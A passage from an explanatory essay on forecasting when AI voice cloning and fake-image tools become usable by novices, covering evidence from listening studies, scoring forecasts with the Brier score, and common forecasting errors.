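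The comparison is somewhat biased in the curve's favor, because the simulated models followed exactly the kind of curve that Bova then fitted. A real model might suddenly improve on long tasks after the evaluator had stopped running them.

Both models also concern AI systems rather than their users, so detecting a fall in the skill threshold takes repeated trials with people. If a crossing is equally likely at any time, trials every two years would detect it a year late on average, and trials every six months would detect it three months late, plus the time needed to run and publish them. For fake images the delay was much longer, because nobody ran a trial with novices until years after DeepNude.

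### Scoring the voice forecast

The forecaster also needs a rule for deciding when the event has happened. For voice cloning, the best evidence comes from *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones* (Barrington, Cooper and Farid, 2025), which tested clones of 220 speakers' voices, made with a commercial product from two short recordings of each speaker. The clones pass the test in the forecast, because the median listener judged a clone and a real recording to be the same person 83 percent of the time, compared with 100 percent for two real recordings.

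It would have failed a different test, in which other listeners judged whether a single clip was real or AI-made. They called 39 percent of the clones and 67 percent of the real voices real, a ratio of 0.58. *Voice clones sound realistic but not (yet) hyperrealistic* (Lavan, Irvine and colleagues, 2025) found that clones made from about four minutes of speech per person could sound as real as human recordings. But the researchers had carefully cleaned up all the clips, which a beginner might not do. If a forecast predicted only that clones would be "convincing", people would argue over whether these results fulfilled it.

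The date is uncertain because nobody has given such a product to a random sample of adults. In January 2024, a political consultant paid a magician $150 for a fake recording of President Biden, which was used in calls telling voters to stay at home. According to Barrington and colleagues, the magician used a product that cost as little as $5 a month. In March 2025, Consumer Reports' *Do These 6 AI Voice Cloning Companies Do Enough to Prevent Misuse?* found that four of six companies didn't take basic steps against unauthorised cloning. Axios' *AI voice-cloning scams* (2025) reports that testers could "easily create" a clone with those four products from publicly available audio. The arithmetic assumes that a panel of judges settles on 2023 as the date.

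The Brier score is the average squared difference between the forecasts and what happened:

Brier score = (1 ÷ N) × Σ (f − o)²

N is the number of questions, f is the probability the forecaster gave, and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. A lower score is better. The University of Virginia Library's *A Brief on Brier Scores* explains that a perfect forecaster scores 0 and one who always answers 50 percent scores 0.25.

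The voice forecast answers seven questions, one for each year from 2018 to 2024: has the event happened by the end of this year? The right answer is no for the first five and yes for the last two, so the score is

(0.26² + 0.44² + 0.57² + 0.67² + 0.73² + 0.21² + 0.17²) ÷ 7 = 0.23

That is barely better than always saying 50 percent. The forecast based on one past case scores 0.18, because it gave a long delay a higher probability. If the judges had chosen 2020, the forecast based on four cases would have done better, scoring 0.10 against 0.16. Someone who had named 2020 with complete confidence would score a perfect 0 if the judges chose 2020 and 0.43 if they chose 2023. The seven questions all depend on a single date, so they amount to one test, and it would take forecasts about many capabilities to show which method is better.

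Brier, a meteorologist at the US Weather Bureau, proposed the score in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability* (1950). He wanted a rule that gave forecasters no reason to say anything except what they believed. If the true chance is p and the forecaster says f, the expected score is (f − p)² + p(1 − p), which is lowest when f equals p. His original version also counts the probability given to "no", so its scores on yes-or-no questions are twice as high. Published scores can be compared directly only if they use the same version.

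### Common errors

Some forecasters make the mistake of waiting for proof of harm before they say the threshold has fallen. The error is easy to recognise because their date for the threshold is also the date of the first scandal, arrest or court case. For fake photographs, anyone who waited for reports from schools would have put the threshold about five years late. Although harm is good evidence that the threshold has already fallen, the absence of harm is only weak evidence that it hasn't.

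Other forecasters count only the best fakes. They usually argue "not yet" by listing flaws, such as a blurred edge or a robotic voice, without asking whether those flaws would prevent the harm. Forecasters can avoid this by making separate forecasts for recognisable and convincing results. If a forecaster gives the same dates for both, the forecast is probably based only on quality.

The third error is to assume that a ban permanently prevents a release, so that the yearly probability drops to zero when the law passes and stays there. Suppose that without a ban there is a 4 percent chance each month that somebody releases a beginner's product, and that the ban halves it. The chance of a release within five years falls from 91 to 70 percent. The ban tends to delay a release, but one within five years is still more likely than not. A forecaster who expects a ban to do better should say how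 much it will lower the monthly chance and for how long, so that others can check that part of the forecast too.
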